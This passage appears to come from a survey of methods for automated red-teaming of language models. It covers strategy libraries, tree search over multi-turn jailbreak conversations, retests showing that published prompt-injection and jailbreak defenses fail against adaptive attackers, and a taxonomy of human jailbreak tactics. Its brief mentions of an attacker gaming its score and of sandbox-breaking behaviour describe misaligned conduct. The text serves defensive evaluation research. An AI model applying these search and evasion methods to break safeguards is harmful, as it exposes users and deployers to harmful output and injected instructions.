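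Liu and colleagues checked their judge and summarizer, both running on Gemma 7B, against five people from outside the team. If chance agreement is one in five, the reported agreement scores correspond to matches on 37 of 42 judge scores and 17 of 20 strategy names. Llama 2 70B did worse, with 18 of 42 and 14 of 20. These tests support the choice of Gemma, but they don't establish that the strategies work, because the evaluators only picked the name that best described a message. A message can use the named strategy and still succeed for another reason.

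A better test would be to repeat an attack on several intents, with and without the proposed change. AutoRedTeamer comes closer to this by testing an attack before storing it, although testing the whole attack doesn't show which part of it mattered.

### What a report on such an attacker should state

The library's size is therefore only the first of several numbers a developer needs. For the attacker with 50 entries, a useful report might contain these:

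| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Entries stored | 50 |
| Entries used at least once | 23 |
| Entries that succeeded at least once | 11 |
| Effective number of entries, by use | 4.9 |
| Effective number after merging the two fictional entries | 3.0 |
| Origin of the 50 stored entries | 10 from people, 40 learned |
| Origin of the 11 successful entries | 7 from people, 4 learned |

The last two rows show that 70% of the entries written by people succeeded at least once, compared with 10% of the learned ones. The learned entries may have been worse, or the attacker may have rarely used them, so the report should also list attempts and successes for each entry. With those figures, a developer could check *PLAGUE*'s claim that only the strategies written by people helped AutoDAN-Turbo.

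The labels "learned" and "written by people" also don't describe an entry's origin in enough detail. An entry falls between the two if the attacker developed it from a strategy in a paper or the summarizer named it from a ready-made list. For learned entries, the report should name the target and the judge, since both affect what enters the library.

A success should count towards a library entry only if the message used that entry's strategy. Pavlova and colleagues found that an attacker model sometimes replies to the description of a technique instead of applying it. Evaluators should therefore label the messages independently and separately list successes that used no entry. A second run with an empty library and the same number of attempts would show how much the library adds to the attacker's success.

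AutoRedTeamer's memory already records uses and successes for each attack, so publishing most of these numbers would take little extra work.

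## Searching a tree of conversations

In tree search, the attacker tries several next messages from the same point in a conversation, compares the replies, and continues from the most promising ones. It does this to look for an attack that works for a single intent, whereas a strategy library carries successful approaches from one conversation to the next.

### How a conversation becomes a tree

A language model keeps no memory between calls. The program that calls it sends the whole conversation each time, so a tester can go back to any earlier turn and send a different message from there. Every point the tester reaches is a node of the tree and holds the conversation up to that point. Four operations give the tree its shape:

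- Branching: the attacker writes several alternative messages at one node, and the target answers each in a separate copy of the conversation.
- Scoring: the judge rates each reply.
- Pruning: the program drops some of the new nodes and never continues them.
- Backtracking: the program returns to an earlier node, usually after a refusal, so the target no longer sees the message it refused.

A common version, beam search, continues only a fixed number of nodes at each turn.

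Conversations in a tree share their early turns, which saves calls. If every node has two branches, five turns take 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 target calls and yield 32 conversations. Running those conversations separately would take 160 calls. But the 32 conversations have only two different openings, whereas about 62 calls is enough for 12 separate five-turn conversations, each with its own opening.

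| Shape, five turns deep | Target calls | Finished conversations | Different openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| Eight openings, each splitting in two at turn four | 56 | 16 | 8 |
| Beam search: four messages per node, three nodes kept per turn | 52 | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Two branches at every node | 62 | 32 | 2 |

Which shape succeeds more often depends on where the difficulty lies. Suppose 30% of openings can lead to success at all. If half of the continuations from such an opening work, the 12 separate conversations have an 86% chance of at least one success, and the tree with two branches per node has 51%. If only a tenth of the continuations work, the tree leads by 43% to 31%. (This treats the 16 endings of each opening as independent, which favors the tree.)

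Opening messages matter most for strategy coverage when the first message fixes the strategy, as it usually does when the attacker adopts a professional role. An attacker can also change strategy partway through a conversation, in which case later branches add variety too.

### The origin: Tree of Attacks with Pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that most later tree searches build on or are compared with. Its tree consists of single prompts, not conversations. The attacker model's input includes the earlier attempts and their scores, but the target receives every prompt as a fresh request.

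At each step the attacker, Vicuna 13B, writes four variations of every prompt still in the tree. GPT-4 first removes the variations that no longer match the intended request. The rest go to the target, and GPT-4 scores the replies from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, breaks ties arbitrarily, and repeats the process up to ten times.

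On 50 AdvBench intents, the method succeeded on 90% against GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 queries. PAIR, which doesn't branch, succeeded on 60% with 37.7 queries. Mehrotra and colleagues then removed parts of the method and tested it against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version | Success (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84 | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72 | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48 | 33.1 |

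The version without branching sends far fewer queries per run, so Mehrotra and colleagues ran it 40 times on each intent and counted the intent as a success if any run succeeded. It averaged only 33.1 queries per intent, so runs on the intents that failed must have averaged fewer than two queries each, although a run could take ten steps. Most runs must have ended almost immediately, probably because a single off-topic draft ends a run that has no other branches. Part of the benefit of branching was therefore that one bad draft didn't end the run, which is different from exploring more approaches.

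Neither test removed the step most likely to affect variety, which is keeping only the ten best scores. The targets are also long out of date. In a comparison from September 2026, the method succeeded on only 8.8% of intents against GPT-5.1, which is itself no longer OpenAI's newest model.

### Branching over several turns

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025), called Siege in an earlier version of the paper, applies beam search to conversations of up to five turns. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 10, and the program keeps the branches with the highest running totals. It drops branches in which the target has conceded little or nothing. It also passes partial concessions, and the tactics that produced them, to the attacker in all the other branches. According to the paper, an AI system called Zochi came up with the idea, ran the experiments and wrote the text, and people checked the results.

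Tempest succeeded on 97% of the JailbreakBench intents against GPT-4, compared with 87.9% for ten attempts with GOAT and 70.9% for ten with Crescendo. Zhou and Arel also describe it as needing fewer queries, at 48.2 against 60 for the other two methods. But 48.2 is an average per success, while 60 is the total for ten attempts of six queries each. GOAT and Crescendo could also stop at their first success, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer queries.

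Success against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. Five independent attempts with a 41% chance each would already reach 93%, so nearly all of this gain could come from the larger budget. Repeated attempts usually help less than this calculation assumes, as with Crescendo against Claude, so the tree may have added more than four points. Comparing five branches with five restarts would measure the tree's contribution.

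Sharing tactics between branches probably helps Tempest succeed, but it also makes the branches more alike. If one branch gets a concession with a research pretext, the others soon receive the same suggestion. Five branches could end up as five versions of one attack, and the success rate would look the same.

DialTree-RPO uses a tree of conversations only to train the attacker, which holds a single conversation during testing. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) had an 8-billion-parameter attacker write four messages at each node, for up to five turns, against the small model Llama 3.2 1B. Because this could produce 1,024 conversations per intent, the program removes malformed and off-topic branches at each turn and keeps a random selection of the rest. It then trains the attacker with GRPO, using a reward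 of 1 if any reply was harmful and 0 otherwise.

It succeeded in one attempt on an average of 81.5% of intents across 12 targets, including 71% against Claude Sonnet 4, which newer Claude models have replaced. Guo and colleagues tested the parts of the method in a smaller setup with two branches per node. These are averages over three targets:

| Training version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.2 |
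| No topic pruning | 69.3 |
| No tree, pruning kept | 66.4 |
| No format pruning | 65.5 |
| No pruning of either kind | 51.2 |

Pruning mattered more than the tree itself. Success also rose as training conversations grew from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. Guo and colleagues suspect that a reward based only on the outcome gives too little guidance in longer conversations.

*AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on backtracking. Dou and Yang ran X-Teaming inside a system that can delete failed messages from the conversation before continuing. On 200 HarmBench intents against the older Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 65% to 76%. The new system succeeded on 47 intents where the original X-Teaming failed, and failed on 25 where the original succeeded. In 36 of the 47, it had deleted at least one message before succeeding, and most of the 47 were in categories where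 an early refusal tends to make the target keep refusing. The system also adds a language model that decides when to go back, so we can't attribute all 11 points to the deletions. Backtracking normally keeps the opening of the conversation, so it more often adjusts the current approach than tries a new one.

### Exploitation and exploration

A tree search has to divide its calls between exploitation, which continues the branch that has scored best so far, and exploration, which tries a less-known branch in case it turns out to be better. Keeping only the top-scoring branches at every turn is almost pure exploitation.

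The upper-confidence rule balances the two. At each node, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

mean score + c√(ln N / n),

where n is the number of times it has tried that branch, N is the number of times it has passed through the node above, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term shrinks each time the search tries the branch and grows slowly while it tries others, so a neglected branch eventually gets another turn if the search runs long enough. A common convention, which *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) follows, gives untried branches an infinite value, so that the search tries each one at least once.

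Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the search has passed through a node 20 times. It chose fictional framing 16 times, with a mean score of 0.6, and topic drift 4 times, with a mean of 0.4. With c = 1.1, fictional framing gets 0.6 + 0.48 = 1.08 and topic drift gets 0.4 + 0.95 = 1.35, so the search tries topic drift next. With c = 0.1, fictional framing gets 0.64 and topic drift gets 0.49, so the search stays with fictional framing.

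Monte Carlo tree search applies this rule from the root downwards and adds a new node where the path ends. It then plays the attack through and updates every node on the path with the result. *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to plan four-turn attacks. For each turn, the search can choose any combination of 18 factors from social psychology, such as authority, urgency or the prospect of a gain. There are 2⁷² possible plans, and the search tries at most 24 per intent.

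Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded on an average of 79.2% of 80 HarmBench intents across six targets, and on 58.8% against GPT-5.1. They report 2.46 queries per intent, but that figure counts only the messages in the conversation the search selected. Running 24 plans of up to four turns each could take 96 calls to the target.

The right value of c depends on the scale of the scores, so a tester who copies c from another study without checking the scale can almost eliminate exploration. Chen and colleagues set c to 1.1, and their formulas use the judge's score from 1 to 5 directly as the reward. After 24 passes, a branch that scored 2 on its only try would have a value of 3.96, while one with a mean of 4 over 20 tries would have 4.44, so the search would continue with the second branch. If the same scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the values would be 2.21 and 1.19, and the search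 would return to the first branch.

No value of c lets the search find strategies that the tree doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues' search did worse than other methods on only one target, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The search succeeded on 42.5% of the intents, while an attack that disguises requests as code reached 52.5% and one based on chains of reasoning reached 46.3%. The 18 factors describe social influence, so they probably don't cover either approach.

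A simpler relative of tree search treats the choice of strategy as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges 164 single-message strategies in a fixed tree with 11 main families. A program chooses a family and then narrower groups until it reaches one strategy. The judge's score then raises or lowers the program's preference for every choice on that path, so a success also makes related strategies more likely. The program has ten tries per intent and carries its preferences over to the next intent. It beat four other methods on six of seven targets, with success rates of 45.6% to 97.9% on those six.

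The shape of such a tree affects coverage before the program has learned anything. The largest family contains 35 strategies and the smallest has two. If all preferences start out equal, each strategy in the smallest family begins with a probability of 1/22, or 4.5%, while those in the largest average 1/385, or 0.26%. Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh suggest reading the learned preferences as a sign of where a target is weak. But if the program has hardly tried a strategy, a low preference for it may only reflect little evidence.

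### How pruning loses strategies

Suppose an attacker has six branches after the first turn. Three use strategy A and score 6, 5 and 5, two use B and score 4 each, and one uses C and scores 3. If the program keeps the top three, it keeps only A branches, and every later message builds on A. If it reserves one place per strategy, as Rainbow Teaming does with its cells, it keeps the A branch that scored 6, one B branch and the C branch. This discards the two A branches that scored 5, which is a loss if A is the only strategy that works. Someone also has to label the branches by strategy, which requires choosing categories, and that is difficult.

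Early scores are especially hard on slow escalation patterns. A judge that measures how harmful a reply is will give a low score to the answer to a harmless opening question, even if the opening is a good one. Here are two invented conversations, scored from 0 to 10:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct pattern: score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct pattern: running total | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
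| Slow pattern: score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Slow pattern: running total | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

Only the slow pattern succeeds, but its total is lower until the last turn. Tempest would probably drop it after the first turn, because the target has conceded nothing. It would often drop Crescendo's harmless openings too. DialTree's random selection doesn't have this bias, and its results suggest that it helps to continue conversations that don't succeed at first. Its share of fully harmful replies rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, so at least a third of its conversations succeeded only after the first turn.

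Some selection rules make the problem worse. *LLaVAShield* (2025) describes a tree search against models that read images as well as text. It scales each branch's exploration bonus by the score of the branch's latest reply, so a branch whose latest reply has the lowest score gets little or no bonus. The rule also considers the best score found further down the branch, which can rescue a slow pattern, but only once the search has followed it far enough to find that score.

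One solution is to score a branch by how likely it is to lead to a successful attack. *COMPASS* (2026), which applies tree search to information-seeking agents, estimates the value of intermediate steps because successful outcomes are rare and take many resources to reach. In a conversation, such an estimate would have to give credit for a harmless reply that brings the attacker closer to its goal, which a score that measures only harm can't do.

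A biased judge also does more damage in a tree than in separate conversations, where a wrong score may affect only one result. Suppose A in the earlier example is fictional framing, and the judge gives two points too many to any reply written as a story. The correct scores are 4, 3 and 3 for A, 4 and 4 for B, and 3 for C. With those scores, the search would keep one branch of A and both branches of B, but with the biased scores it keeps all three branches of A. Rescoring the results with a better judge can't fix this, because the search never continued the branches of B.

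A tree search has to rank many low-scoring replies long before it finds a high-scoring one, and the scores that decide this early pruning may also be the least reliable. In *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), three models scored every reply on a five-point scale. They disagreed mostly about whether a reply was a 1, an outright refusal, or a 2, a refusal that acknowledges the topic or offers an alternative. All three agreed on the replies that counted as successful attacks.

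### When the search wanders off

Wide search also risks wasting queries on branches that no longer pursue the intent. Without its off-topic filter, Tree of Attacks with Pruning sent almost two and a half times as many queries and succeeded less often. Mehrotra and colleagues explain that off-topic prompts can fill all ten places and push out the relevant ones. In DialTree, removing only the topic filter lowered the success rate by about seven points.

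Owiredu-Ashley observed a more gradual failure and called it attacker drift. The attacker was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on single messages and then used in conversations. In early 30-turn runs, it began to abandon the attack and imitate the target's friendly tone after about 15 turns. Between turns 20 and 30, it politely thanked the target. Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to the conversation filling up with the target's helpful text, which the attacker then continues in the same style.

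The drift is a reason to limit a tree's depth but not its width. It appeared in long single conversations, while the trees described here are only four or five turns deep. Owiredu-Ashley doesn't say how often it happened, and the attacker's training on single messages probably contributed. A wide tree may even limit the damage, because the search can drop a branch that drifts and continue the others.

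Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten turns, told the attacker to stay on its objective, and ran 15 conversations against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all since superseded. Four succeeded, three of them on the first message. In the others, the targets mostly settled into refusing by the later turns. If that holds more widely, new openings are a better use of calls than deeper branches. DialTree's success at later turns suggests the opposite, though it used a different attacker and different targets. Fifteen conversations are too few to decide the question.

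Checking each branch against the intent seems to prevent wandering better than keeping only the highest-scoring branches, but it can also remove good attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues count a prompt as off-topic unless it asks for the same information as the intent. This works for single prompts, but in a conversation, topic drift and splitting both begin with messages that ask for something else, so applying the check at the first turn would remove them. A tester could apply it only in later turns, or check instead whether the attacker's plan still leads to the intent.

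### Tree shape and strategy coverage

No study appears to have counted how many strategies trees of different shapes find. Guo and colleagues come closest. During the first 100 steps of training, they measured Self-BLEU, the overlap in wording between conversations, for different numbers of branches per node:

| Branches per node | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | 0.554 | 0.221 | 0.160 | 0.269 |

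Variety increased up to four branches but fell with eight, because the attacker began to write messages with similar meanings. Success also rose from one branch to four, and Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that varied training produces a better attacker.

Self-BLEU measures wording, however, not strategy. The measurements were also taken during training, so they don't show how varied the finished attacker is. Guo and colleagues read some of its conversations and found approaches that were missing from its initial training examples, including gradual escalation and switching between languages. This shows the attacker learned new strategies, but not whether a wider tree would have found more.

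A direct test would give each of the four shapes in the first table about 60 target calls per intent, with the same attacker and judge. Someone would then label all the conversations, including the pruned ones, by strategy and compare the shapes at equal numbers of successes. A fifth run could repeat the beam search with one place reserved for each strategy. For 100 intents, each run would take about 6,000 target calls, not much more than the roughly 4,800 that Tempest's average implies for its test on GPT-4.

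## Twelve defenses retested with stronger and more varied attackers

Besides training a model to refuse, developers can add defenses such as a filter that checks every message. Papers introducing these defenses often report attack success rates near zero, but those rates depend heavily on which attacker the developers used. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defenses with stronger attackers and reached success rates above 90% against most of them.

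Only two of the twelve are defenses against jailbreaks. The other ten are defenses against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user, such as an email, so that the model acts against the user. The study provides direct evidence about how to test a defense, but each attack was a single piece of text rather than a conversation, so the evidence about conversational attackers is only indirect.

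### The defenses and their original tests

The twelve defenses fall into four kinds:

- Prompting (three defenses): the developer adds text to the model's input, for instance by repeating the user's request.
- Training (three): the developer trains the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering (four): a separate model classifies text as safe or unsafe.
- Secret knowledge (two): the system runs a hidden check whose details the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

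According to Nasr and colleagues, developers usually test such defenses with either a fixed set of attacks that worked on earlier models or a general-purpose attack program that has a small budget and isn't adapted to the defense. Some developers went further, including those of Data Sentinel, a secret-knowledge defense, who also tried simple adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none.

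### Four families of attack

The retests used four families of attack. In all four, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result and uses the promising attempts to write the next ones.

A gradient attack uses the model's internal values to calculate which changes to the text would make a harmful answer more likely. Nasr and colleagues consider these attacks unreliable on language models and used them against only one defense.

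The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing each defense. In each of 32 sessions per case, it had five rounds to improve a text. GRPO updated the attacker between sessions.

In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts using the target's output and a score from another model. The attack stored the attempts in a MAP-Elites archive like the one in Rainbow Teaming, but with length and diversity as the grid's features. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per case.

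For the human attack, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could see what the model did with their text, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defense.

### What the retests found

These are the highest success rates that the automated attacks reached:

| Kind | Defense | Success (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
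| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95 | Search |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95 | Search |
| Prompting | RPO | 98 | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100 | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | StruQ | 100 | Reinforcement learning |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96 | Search |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | 90 or more | Search |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 71 | Search |
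| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Above 80 | Reinforcement learning |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | 95 | Search |

The figure for Data Sentinel is slightly different because it measures how accurately the model performed the attacker's task instead of the user's. The team checked successes by hand because the reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without actually succeeding.

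For most of the prompt-injection defenses, Nasr and colleagues also ran a fixed attack, a single template from a public benchmark called AgentDojo. Comparing it with the search on two models, both since superseded, shows how little the fixed attack could reveal (success rates in percent):

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
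| None | 30 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 0 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 0 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 0 | 56 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 71 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a developer who used it to test a new defense on that model would have measured a success rate of zero even if the defense did nothing. On Gemini, the fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard or MELON, but the search succeeded 71% of the time against one and 89% against the other.

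The success rates above 90% also depend on the model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search's success rate never exceeded 81%, and Spotlighting seems to have lowered it from 75% to 47%, although it made almost no difference on Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. They also found that results varied a lot between runs, so some of the differences between defenses may be due to chance.

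The human participants beat every challenge, but a challenge counted as beaten if anyone succeeded once. Individual submissions succeeded much less often, at rates ranging from 43.7% down to values that round to zero. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with the PromptGuard filter than without it. Participants chose which challenges to try and how often, so this difference doesn't show that the filter helped attackers.

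### An earlier test with human conversations

A year earlier, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap using conversations in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. They hired experienced testers to attack four defenses, all built on the now outdated Llama 3 8B. The testers attempted 240 HarmBench intents through an ordinary chat interface, and each had up to 30 minutes per intent. If the first tester only partly succeeded, a second started from scratch. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success.

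Li and colleagues compared the testers with six automated attacks, all of which use a single message. The "six combined" row counts an intent as broken if any of the six attacks worked:

| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers (%) | 51.7 | 75.4 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Six combined (%) | 8.3 | 10.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Best single automated attack (%) | 5.4 | 5.8 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

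CYGNET, a commercial model, appeared safer than RR under automated attacks, but human testers broke CYGNET more often than RR. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers' own paper, where the test conditions may have differed.

The successful conversations became a public dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, with 2,912 messages in 537 conversations. Li and colleagues removed the model's replies and some sensitive conversations. Testers labeled each conversation with its main tactic, using seven categories that the company had developed over dozens of commercial projects:

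- Direct request: asking openly for the harmful content.
- Echoing: having the model repeat, confirm or expand a harmful statement.
- Hidden intention: a series of messages that look harmless individually but add up to a harmful request.
- Injection: supplying a specific input to produce a particular output.
- Obfuscation: burying the harmful content in harmless material.
- Output format: requiring a particular style or layout.
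- Request framing: adding a context, such as fiction or urgency, that makes compliance more likely.

Direct requests, hidden intention and obfuscation worked against all four defenses. Hidden intention is the category closest to the escalation patterns conversational attackers use. Fiction belongs to another category, request framing. In a survey, several testers said fictional framing, normally one of their main tactics, worked less well than usual against some of the defenses, though other testers still succeeded with it. Testing with an attacker that had collapsed onto fiction might have made those defenses look stronger than they were.

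The labels cover only successes and allow one tactic per conversation, even if the tester combined several, so they don't show which tactic is most effective.

### Separating the causes

Stronger attackers may succeed more often because they try different strategies, adapt to the defense, use more computation, have human skill or hold longer conversations. Most comparisons in the two studies change several of these at once:

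| Comparison | Success (%) | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack and search, GPT-5 Mini without a defense | 0 and 75 | Strategies, feedback, number of attempts |
| Search without and with knowledge of MELON | 76 and 95 | Knowledge of the defense |
| Search and the best individual participant | 69 and 75 | Skill, strategies, number of attempts |
| Search and all participants together | 69 and 100 | Skill, strategies, number of attempts and of people |
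| Six automated attacks and human testers, RR | 8.3 and 51.7 | Turns, skill, strategies, feedback, time |

None of the comparisons isolates strategy coverage. The one between the fixed attack and the search is the most suggestive, because Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the search's attacks. The search mostly used known types of disguise, language and format that the single template didn't cover, which fits the view that the original tests left out publicly known strategies. But the search also learned from the target's replies and had up to 800 attempts.

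Two more runs would separate these effects. The first would send a wide selection of known strategies to the target without feedback, using as many attempts as the full search. The second would let the search adapt its wording but restrict it to a single strategy. If the first did nearly as well as the full search and the second did much worse, coverage would be the main cause.

Nasr and colleagues came close to testing variety directly when they replaced the MAP-Elites archive with a simpler evolutionary search that kept all its attempts in one pool. The archive worked better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. They don't publish the numbers, and the archive groups attacks by length and diversity rather than strategy.

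In Li and colleagues' table, the best single automated attack against DERTA broke 35.0% of the intents, while all six together broke 68.3%. The attacks evidently succeeded on different intents, perhaps because different approaches suit different requests. But the combination also had six budgets instead of one, which could explain some of the gain.

The MELON comparison is the cleanest of the five. The search attacked the same model with and without knowledge of the defense, and that knowledge raised its success rate from 76% to 95%, or by about 15 of the 80 cases. The comparison still doesn't fully separate adaptation from strategy, because the attacker used its knowledge to write a kind of attack designed for MELON, which a tester working from a general list of strategies would probably have missed.

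Computation also matters, as MT-JailBench showed for conversational attackers, but large budgets explain less of the gap than one might expect. The median successful search needed 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini, depending on the defense. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so much of the 800-query budget brought little benefit.

The headline comparison overstates the evidence for human skill. Participants together succeeded on all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69%. But up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and the search had one run. Even if each of 200 people had a 2% chance of success, and their attempts were independent, there would be a 98% chance that at least one succeeded. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best reached 75%, about two scenarios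 more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The effect of conversation length is hard to judge from Li and colleagues' results. About 92% of the successful HarmBench conversations took more than one turn, but no group of testers was limited to a single message, so we don't know how many of those intents they could have broken with just one. Li and colleagues suggest testing this in a future experiment.

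Both studies tested the Circuit Breakers defense, which Li and colleagues call RR. In their study, the six single-message attacks had a combined success rate of 8.3% against it, and human conversations had a success rate of 51.7%. A year later, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded every time, also with single messages, so breaking the defense required neither human skill nor a long conversation. However, the later attack's scoring used the model's word probabilities, which ordinary chat users don't see, and the two studies may have used different versions of the model.

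Newer models show a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports results from four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using 7,826 intents. Anthropic has since released successors to both models. Most attacks failed. According to the abstract, fixed disguises hardly worked anymore, and attacks that adapt over repeated attempts accounted for most of the remaining successes. As in the earlier comparison, the fixed and adaptive attacks differ in both strategy and use of feedback.

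### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are still useful because they need few runs and are repeatable. One attempt on each of the 80 AgentDojo cases takes 80 runs, whereas the search could use up to 64,000. Human testing is much slower. Li and colleagues' testers broke RR on 124 intents in an average of 13.9 minutes each. If the other 116 intents each took one tester the full half hour, testing this one defense took about 87 hours, not counting the reviews.

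A developer can also run a fixed set of attacks on every new version of a model to see whether anything got worse. An adaptive attack is less suited to this, because its result can change from run to run even if the model stays the same. A rise in the fixed attacks' success rate is a clear warning, but a low rate is not evidence that other attacks will fail too.

Defenders can also object that an attacker with unlimited resources doesn't match the threat to a deployed system. Nasr and colleagues assume large amounts of computation because they want to know whether a defense can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. They argue that a defense that fails after a day on a cluster of processors isn't secure in the way good encryption is. A company worried mainly about casual misuse may still find it worthwhile to make every attack take a day.

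Some of the attackers also had information that a real adversary might lack. In the tests of filters, the search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A deployed product can hide the score, limit the number of messages and suspend accounts that send many suspicious ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters a useful layer of defense against unsophisticated attacks.

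Limits on messages would have to be strict, though. An ordinary user could send a median of 13 to 46 queries, and an adversary could spread them over several accounts. In prompt injection, the adversary could practice on a copy of the product and then send the victim only the finished text. Li and colleagues point out that their half-hour limit may understate the danger, since a real adversary usually cares about only a few requests and can spend much longer on them.

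A defense also has to leave the model usable. PIGuard resisted the search better than the other filters, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defense. Blocking everything would reduce the attack success rate to zero, so evaluations need to report how well the system still works alongside the attack results.

The twelve defenses aren't a random sample, since Nasr and colleagues left out defenses in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any outside material. They excluded these because injected text can't change the plan, so the attack would fail in most cases. Such defenses suit only some tasks, but without them the study doesn't support the claim that every defense fails against a strong attacker.

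### What Anthropic's system cards disclose

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe how it tested new models, report both multi-turn and adaptive tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has sections on multi-turn conversations, safeguard robustness, and adaptive attackers in coding, computer use and web browsing. According to its executive summary, multi-turn behavior was in line with that of Opus 4.8 and resistance to prompt injection improved. The summary gives no attack success rates and doesn't describe the attackers' strategies.

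Opus 5.5 replaced that model in September. Anthropic reports in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) that the new model improved in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons and got worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. These categories group conversations by intent, so they don't show which strategies worked. Anthropic also writes that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how many strategies the testers tried.

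For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on surveillance to match changes in how adversaries behave. Such updates can improve coverage, but they make scores harder to compare with those of earlier models unless the developer also reruns the old tests.

System cards can give more detail about the attacker's budget. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for the older Claude Opus 4.5 reported success rates over repeated attempts in reinforcement-learning campaigns of 200 attempts. Readers can compare that budget with those in published studies, but they can't tell from the number of attempts how many strategies the attacker tried.

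The same question arises when a developer claims that two models are equally robust. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and said its safeguards were as robust as those of Fable 5.1, although they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before its release. To judge the claim, a reader would need to know how often the attackers used each strategy against each version, and whether the attackers knew how the safeguards worked.

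## Testing defenses on strategies they were not trained on

Samvelyan and colleagues trained a model to refuse the attacks in their archives. The model may have learned to recognize harmful requests, or only one attacker's writing style. To find out which, a developer has to test the defense on strategies left out of its training.

### How a defense learns an attacker's habits

An automated attacker's conversations share many patterns. They may all last five turns, open with a persona, or start from a historical figure. Training rewards a model for using any feature that separates the attacks from the harmless conversations in its data, and these patterns can be easier to detect than the harm itself.

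The harmless conversations also matter, because if they are all about cooking and the attacks are all about weapons, the model can learn to refuse based on topic. *SafeDream* (2026), a study of early jailbreak detection, pairs each attack with a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length. Topic and length then don't distinguish the two, but writing style still might, because GPT-4o wrote the harmless conversations and other programs wrote the attacks.

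Rahman and colleagues found narrow learning when they trained Llama 3 8B on SafeMTData, a dataset that Ren and colleagues had made with their attacker, ActorAttack. After the training, ActorAttack's success rate on HarmBench intents fell from 79.0% to 21.4%, but X-Teaming's rose from 85.5% to 91.8%. A developer who tested only with ActorAttack would have reported a large improvement, although the training gave no protection against X-Teaming. The training did generalize beyond ActorAttack, since the listed success rate for Crescendo also fell, from 60% to 12%.

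### Splitting by strategy

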